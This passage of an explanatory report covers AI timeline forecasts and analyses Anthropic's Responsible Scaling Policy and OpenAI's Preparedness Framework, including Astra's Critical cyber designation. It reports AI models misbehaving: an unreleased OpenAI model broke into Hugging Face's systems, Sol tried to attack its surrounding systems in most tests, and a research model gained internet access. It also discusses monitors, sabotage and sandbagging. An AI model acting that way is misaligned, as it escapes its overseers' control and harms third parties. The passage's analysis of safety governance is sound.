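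Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside the companies. Extrapolating the trend gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon at Google (about 9 minutes). The gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold when he compares the same models on both measures. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend.

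Naam's comparison is the best evidence that the benchmark overstates what models do at work, though the exact ratios are uncertain. METR's tasks are solvable and clearly stated, whereas real requests may be vague or impossible, and a person might fail those too. Naam discusses this objection, and another that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. A constant 40-fold gap would delay the extrapolated dates by about 5.3 doublings, or 21 months if the doubling time is four months. A growing gap would be far more serious, because it would mean that the doubling time on real work is longer than four months. Four months of company data can't show whether the gap is constant or growing.

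### Modelling research automation

Some forecasters try to predict when AI will take over AI research. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, has built the most detailed public model. One of its milestones is an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A later milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that the company would prefer AI alone to the world's best human researchers without AI.

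The project first used METR's horizons to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

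Their preferred method now starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.5, which they assume doubles at regular intervals: 0.5, 1, 2, 4. The forecast is the date when the extra speed reaches what an automated coder would provide. This measure is closer to what matters than a benchmark is, but it depends on people's estimates of their own speed, which are often badly wrong. Another method extrapolates AI companies' revenue.

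Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI now speeds up progress about 1.7-fold, a level reached five months earlier than *AI 2027* projected. In August Kokotajlo had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By 10 November all the forecasters on the team thought one would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down.

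Their dates still seem quite unstable, since they shifted this much in three months, based largely on one assessment with much of its evidence redacted. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he thinks the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. A shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later.

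### How past forecasts have done

Todd has compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months, and concludes that nearly everyone expected too little. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, were the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
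|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
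| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecast was even further from the outcome. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd thinks AI reached that point in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. He notes that formal validation could take several years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, followed in November, about 28 years before the median date. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had made a much bolder forecast in July 2025, which Gary Marcus called "pure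 fantasy".

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took between six and 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record, with four misses among the five predictions it had settled by September. Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman had expected agents to join the workforce that year. Hinton had thought AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The fourth miss was Amodei's prediction in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reported that share for its own code in September 2026, 18 months after he spoke, which is the upper end of Todd's range. The rest of the software industry may take longer.

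The two scores are compatible. The Ledger marks the most prominent claims right or wrong, so a forecast that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does. Todd looks at how far off the forecasts were.

Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, with median dates somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) first found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised this to about 75% as more data came in. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and the range of 70% to 90% that Todd quotes also comes from their project, so it is not an independent check. The scenario was too cautious on revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September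 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion.

This record is limited evidence about AGI because it covers test scores, revenue and use, and nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI. Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment by now have been right, as Todd acknowledges. Someone could have predicted every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about how soon AI will be able to do a whole job. The record is a good reason to distrust slow forecasts for tasks a computer can check, but a weaker reason to distrust them for anything else.

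### Disagreements about words and about the world

Huang said that AGI had arrived and Hassabis said it was two to three years off, though both had seen the same models. They disagree mostly about the definition of AGI. Musk's "smarter than any human" and Erdil's "full automation" are also different targets, because full automation includes physical work, which would probably require many years of building robots.

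Definitions can also hide real disagreement. Legg expects full AGI, which is close to what Hassabis means by AGI, in the early 2030s. Hassabis expects it sooner, in 2028 or 2029. Legg's date is earlier than Hassabis's only because it is for minimal AGI, which he expects three to six years before full AGI.

Forecasts can differ widely even when people answer the same question. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo and Erdil estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. Sarma and colleagues find more generally that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often predict very different dates.

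Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that even a 20% chance is high enough to need a serious plan. They will learn fairly soon whose forecast is closer, because both made predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

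## Anthropic's stated risk strategy

Anthropic bases its strategy on the assumption that nobody knows how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Its 2023 essay "Core Views on AI Safety" describes three possibilities. If the problem is easy, methods much like today's will make powerful systems behave well, and the main dangers will come from misuse and rapid social change. If it is moderately hard, AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large research effort could prevent one. If it is extremely hard, nobody will make such systems safe in time, and the most useful thing Anthropic could do is show this and warn others. The company therefore pursues research that would help in each case, including work to find out which case is true.

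Anthropic also argued that this research needs the most capable models, since some dangers appear only in them, and that a company at the frontier can influence the rest of the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this influence the "Race to the Top" and gives an example from hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

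The standard objection is that a safety-minded company at the frontier also speeds up the race, because it gives its rivals one more competitor to beat. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly. He replies that many organisations can build powerful AI, so the size of the risk depends on how they build it, and that Anthropic's example makes the others more careful. He also argues that a halt would be infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

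This argument is hard to settle because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, which supports the company's case. But METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which is what the objectors feared.

### The promise in versions 1 and 2

Anthropic's safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to stop if a model crossed a capability threshold without a matching set of safeguards in place. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly undefined. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy"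 models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The early versions of the policy affected what Anthropic built. To meet ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025, the company developed classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted to a few small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

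Anthropic also loosened some requirements. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Version 2.2, which took effect in the same month as the ASL-3 safeguards, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded one.

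### Why Anthropic gave it up

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the rule that Anthropic must have the safeguards or stop. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.
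- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. The research organisation RAND describes its top standard for protecting model weights, SL5, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have written easier requirements for the higher levels, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

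Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported the change as the end of a pledge to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked how far the company had broken promises and benefited from people's trust in them. He wrote in a follow-up that many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he admitted that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

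Karnofsky's point about the wording is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the charge. Someone deciding in 2024 whether to work for Anthropic would reasonably have given more weight to a "public commitment" than to an exception elsewhere in the document. A promise that lapses when rivals refuse to make it also gives the least protection in a close race, when people need it most. To its credit, Anthropic announced the change openly, before it had to choose between stopping and breaking its promise.

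GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute for AI governance, lists measures that Anthropic still promises to take whatever its competitors do. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will keep at least ASL-3 protections. For AI that might sabotage its owner's work, it promises to describe its models' abilities and its monitoring, and for automated research, to pursue goals that it sets for itself. The commitments are therefore less specific for abilities that are harder to control.

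### What version 3.4 requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds and separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
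|---|---|---|
| AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply such protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near RAND's SL4, one level below the top |
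| AI with enough access and skill to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Publish its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research | Security research, complete logs of AI development, alignment tests, and Risk Reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers hostile states, insiders up to the chief executive, and the AI's own goals |

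Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It expects to meet the recommendations on known weapons and sabotage, but does not guarantee that it will.

The research threshold has two tests, either of which is sufficient, and for now both apply only to AI research. A company's models meet the first if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or is expected to, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have before. The doubling must plausibly come in large part from automation, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, or a ninefold increase in effective compute, while a year at double speed would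 bring an 81-fold increase.

A revision in July narrowed the doubling test. Suppose new ideas became so hard to find that the pace of progress would have halved, but AI tools kept it steady. AI would then be doubling the pace, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't indicate. This is a sensible reading of the danger, but it allows a company to become very dependent on AI for its research without meeting the threshold.

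Version 3 also introduced two kinds of public document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". One goal, set on 19 February 2026, was to find ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met this goal in October, almost three months early, using an automated system. Anthropic made that comparison itself, but a goal with a deadline at least gives outsiders something to check.

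Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. In each one, it must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also acknowledge a large risk as large even if rivals' models are equally dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve it.

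Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the report's redactions prevent the public from judging its conclusions. The Trust can also require a review of all or part of any report, though that review may be private. The Trust must approve the reviewing organisation, which must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers see an almost unredacted report. In a public review, they may publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential details.

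### The clauses about competitors

Appendix A contains competitor clauses, provisions that tie what Anthropic must do to what its rivals do. The two strictest concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
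- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but need not delay anything.

None of these clauses requires a delay in a close race with a careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and it clarified this in April after readers asked. The company would therefore use its own judgement at the time, when commercial pressure would be greatest.

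### The August Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its second, was published on 14 August and covered models up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It rated the risk from automated research as low and judged that its models had not met the threshold. But it was less confident than before because, as a news item on Webull explains, its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models.

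Anthropic also disclosed a failure in its protections against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover these chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors are easier to identify than members of the public, so the danger was presumably smaller than the number of chats suggests. But the classifiers are part of the policy's most specific commitment, and Anthropic missed the gap for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by a security blogger. The episode also supports the use of Risk Reports, which must cover notable departures from the safeguards Anthropic has described.

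METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion about automated research in its February report. METR reviewed two sections of the August report separately. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

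METR used much more internal data in its review of the section on automated research. It found that the risk was low but that the threshold had plausibly been crossed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an implied speed-up of 1.97 from the private report. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

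The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, given the wide confidence interval on METR's public estimate. Anthropic replaced its old policy partly because its thresholds were too ambiguous, but the same ambiguity arose under the new one within six months.

### The threshold met in November

In a filing for its stock-market listing on 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On 9 November it published a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. In a filing the next day, Zinner reports, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible because Anthropic counts a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

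Acting on a forecast makes sense because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time the progress appears in benchmark scores. But outsiders cannot check this forecast, because Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected. METR says the material Anthropic required it to withhold includes forecasts for future models.

On 18 November, the day before trading began, Anthropic said it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The statement almost certainly refers to the same threshold. Activation puts the company's plans for that threshold into effect, including the security research and the complete logs, but does not trigger an automatic halt. Some of those plans were already under way. Version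 2 would have required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards before it trained or released a model at the corresponding level.

The competitor clauses probably don't require a delay either. They would do so only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival was close, and Amodei wrote later that month that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". It is also unclear whether outside review is now compulsory without a request from the Trust, because the automatic rule applies only if a particular model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

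In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. Anthropic did rewrite this threshold in April and July 2026. But in November it declared the threshold met before any released model had clearly met it, which counts against the prediction.

### The MisAnthropic Statement and other criticism

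Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, declared in a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan (2026) mentions the statement in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* without giving its title, but it is probably the MisAnthropic Statement. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them.

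The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a separate statement on 18 November condemning Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement and calling for limits on its political influence. According to Techkoll, the signatories include psychologist Steven Pinker and xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improvement was their competitive advantage.

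Good evidence supports part of Tegmark's charge. Mowshowitz found a claim in the October filing that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve self-improvement. The company's public warnings can still be sincere, since someone who thinks the race is dangerous but unavoidable might want both to win it and to slow it down. But an insincere company would behave in much the same way, unless doing so meant giving up something valuable.

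### What Anthropic paused

Amodei announced something of this kind in his essay of 30 November, and Nolan presents part of it as an attempt to address the critics' concerns. News reports differed on what Anthropic had paused. In the clearest account, a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), the company delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

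CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. This may be a separate measure, because Lotz lists "pausing model launches" among Anthropic's voluntary practices. But neither account names a model that Anthropic was holding back or gives dates for such a pause. Nolan's headline also refers to a release, though the article describes a delay in training, which would also delay the eventual release.

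Anthropic did not pause AI development as a whole, which Amodei again called infeasible and undesirable. Neither Lotz nor Nolan reports that it withdrew any existing model or stopped improving the ones it had already pretrained. It could therefore use the chips meant for the new model to give its current ones more reinforcement learning, so waiting would set it back less. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every four months, six weeks is about a third of the doubling time.

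The company also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Nolan reports that Amodei wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models across the industry. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others.

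These are real costs, but investors didn't seem worried. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Anthropic also went further than Mowshowitz had expected in October, when he concluded from the filing that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. But version 3.4 doesn't appear to have required the delay, so it wouldn't prevent Anthropic from ending the delay early.

In January 2027, Anthropic will decide whether its progress on safety and security is good enough to start training. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to publish a policy framework that month on how fast AI development should proceed.

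## OpenAI's stated risk strategy

OpenAI's strategy starts with iterative deployment, which means releasing AI in steps and using what happens to make the next release safer. In 2019, by contrast, it held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In its 2025 statement "How we think about safety and alignment", OpenAI explained that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden leap, so it thought the only way to practise was to treat weak systems with unusual caution. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks developers can learn from each one how to handle the next.

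There is a good argument for releasing AI systems gradually. No test can imitate millions of users, who find uses and tricks that a developer's staff never thought of. Mistakes also do less damage while systems are weak, and schools, companies and governments have time to adapt.

But people can learn from a mistake only if they can recover from it. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, OpenAI would learn too late. Experience with weak models can also mislead, because some abilities appear suddenly and a model with hidden aims might behave well throughout a small release. Some dangers also arise during training and testing, before there are any customers to learn from.

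OpenAI accepts part of this objection. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant for harms that would be immediate or could not feasibly be undone. In a footnote, OpenAI concedes that harms which have never happened may need significant safeguards in advance. It therefore plans to learn from use where it can correct its errors, and to set limits beforehand where it can't. This plan depends on recognising which abilities need limits before they cause harm.

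### What version 2 covers

OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025. Version 2 defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI tracks an ability if it could plausibly cause harm on that scale, if tests can measure it, and if the harm would be both new and either immediate or irreversible. "New" means that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools available in 2021. Three areas meet these criteria:

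| Tracked category | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
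| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI rates a model High if it makes an existing danger worse and Critical if it creates an unprecedented one. For self-improvement, a model would be Critical if it were a superhuman research agent or if it sped up model development to five times its 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at that pace instead of about 20.

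OpenAI also studies five model abilities that it doesn't yet track in this way, including deliberately doing badly on safety tests, undermining safeguards, and surviving and replicating without human help. Version 2 dropped persuasion from the tracked categories. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company will instead address it through measures such as restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse.

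### What the thresholds require

Before release, a model rated High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must keep it secure during development. In the cybersecurity category, OpenAI also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. In the self-improvement category, the only specific requirement at High is better security. OpenAI could therefore sell a model that greatly speeds up AI research without adding any safeguard against that use.

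At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. In all three categories, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework does not contain such a standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

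Before a release, OpenAI estimates what a determined attacker could get out of the model by running automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, using the best available tools. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outsiders. The group then reviews a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation.

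The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But the framework doesn't require leadership to get the board's approval before a release.

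Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If the other developer has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would meet that last condition.

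A less noticeable provision could have a similar effect to the competitor clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including those of rivals. A rival's dangerous release could therefore make OpenAI's own safeguards look sufficient, and OpenAI wouldn't have to use the competitor clause or announce anything.

### Whether the text guarantees any mitigation

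Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) critiqued version 2 in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They used affordance analysis, which sorts a text's provisions by how strongly they push the reader towards or away from an action, such as whether they demand, encourage or only allow it. They concluded that the framework asks OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of AI risks, encourages it to release systems with "medium" capabilities, and allows its chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

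The first criticism is accurate, but OpenAI intended the framework to be narrow and has other policies for lesser harms. The second criticism uses a term that version 2 had abandoned, as OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels because it had not used them in applying the framework. Its underlying point still holds, because the framework requires no safeguards for a model just below High.

The criticism about the chief executive is the strongest. Version 2 uses plenty of firm words, such as "must", "require" and "halt", but OpenAI doesn't define how much risk can remain when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. The chief executive both decides whether safeguards meet that standard and may accept the remaining risk. OpenAI also describes its lists of safeguards against misuse and misbehaving models as "illustrative", so leaving out any one of them would not break the policy.

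The security requirements are firmer. OpenAI says it "will require" practices including layered defences, strict limits on access and regular outside audits for High models. Releasing a High model without any of these would clearly violate its own text.

The paper's title is right if a guarantee means a safeguard that nobody at OpenAI can waive, though most voluntary company policies would probably fail that test. The analysis shows what OpenAI could do without breaking its rules, not what it is likely to do. The Critical rules first came into use a year later, with Astra.

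### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would count under this framework but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's threshold, which is in the thousands.

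The new framework also covers more kinds of risk. It has categories for cyberattacks, weapons (including nuclear ones), harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI added manipulation a year after dropping persuasion from its other framework, but it calls its approach "exploratory" and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. Most of the framework's levels for loss of control are also exploratory.

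OpenAI says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but it doesn't give a number for that level. The top tier for cyberattacks matches the Critical threshold almost word for word, yet the document doesn't require OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches that tier. The procedural rules are better because they require OpenAI to present material changes to the board committee and publish them, with its reasons, within 30 days.

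OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The company now has one document written mainly for regulators and another, written for its own use, that contains the stricter rule on halting development.

### Astra becomes the first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested it might be the first public case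 of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

Astra was one reason for the changes that summer. Another was that in July, during an internal test, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed the first pause. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI tested safeguards on smaller runs. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute of whatever it monitored. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

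Four days later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that too. Experts also saw Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

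OpenAI judged that its safeguards were nevertheless sufficient for release, on these conditions:

- It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. On tests using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol.
- Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk face broader refusals and closer monitoring.
- OpenAI planned to extend the most advanced hacking abilities from the first testers to people who defend computer systems, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.
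- Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop work that looks unauthorised.

A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but it would be poor protection on its own. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards to catch what the model fails to refuse. Its case for release depends on the model's refusals and these safeguards together.

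OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack the systems around it instead of doing an assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test to catch a kind of misbehaviour it already knew about, so a new kind could go unnoticed.

It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development. It continued some training of Astra in August, when it already thought the model might be Critical. OpenAI could reply that its new security requirements were the Critical standard, and that it allowed only work that met them. The framework doesn't say that OpenAI must publish the standard. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it released Astra two days after the designation without doing so. The framework clearly slowed the company down, which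 counts against the most cynical reading of Coggins and colleagues. But outsiders still could not compare the safeguards with a standard fixed in advance.

### The second pause

OpenAI paused work again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours.

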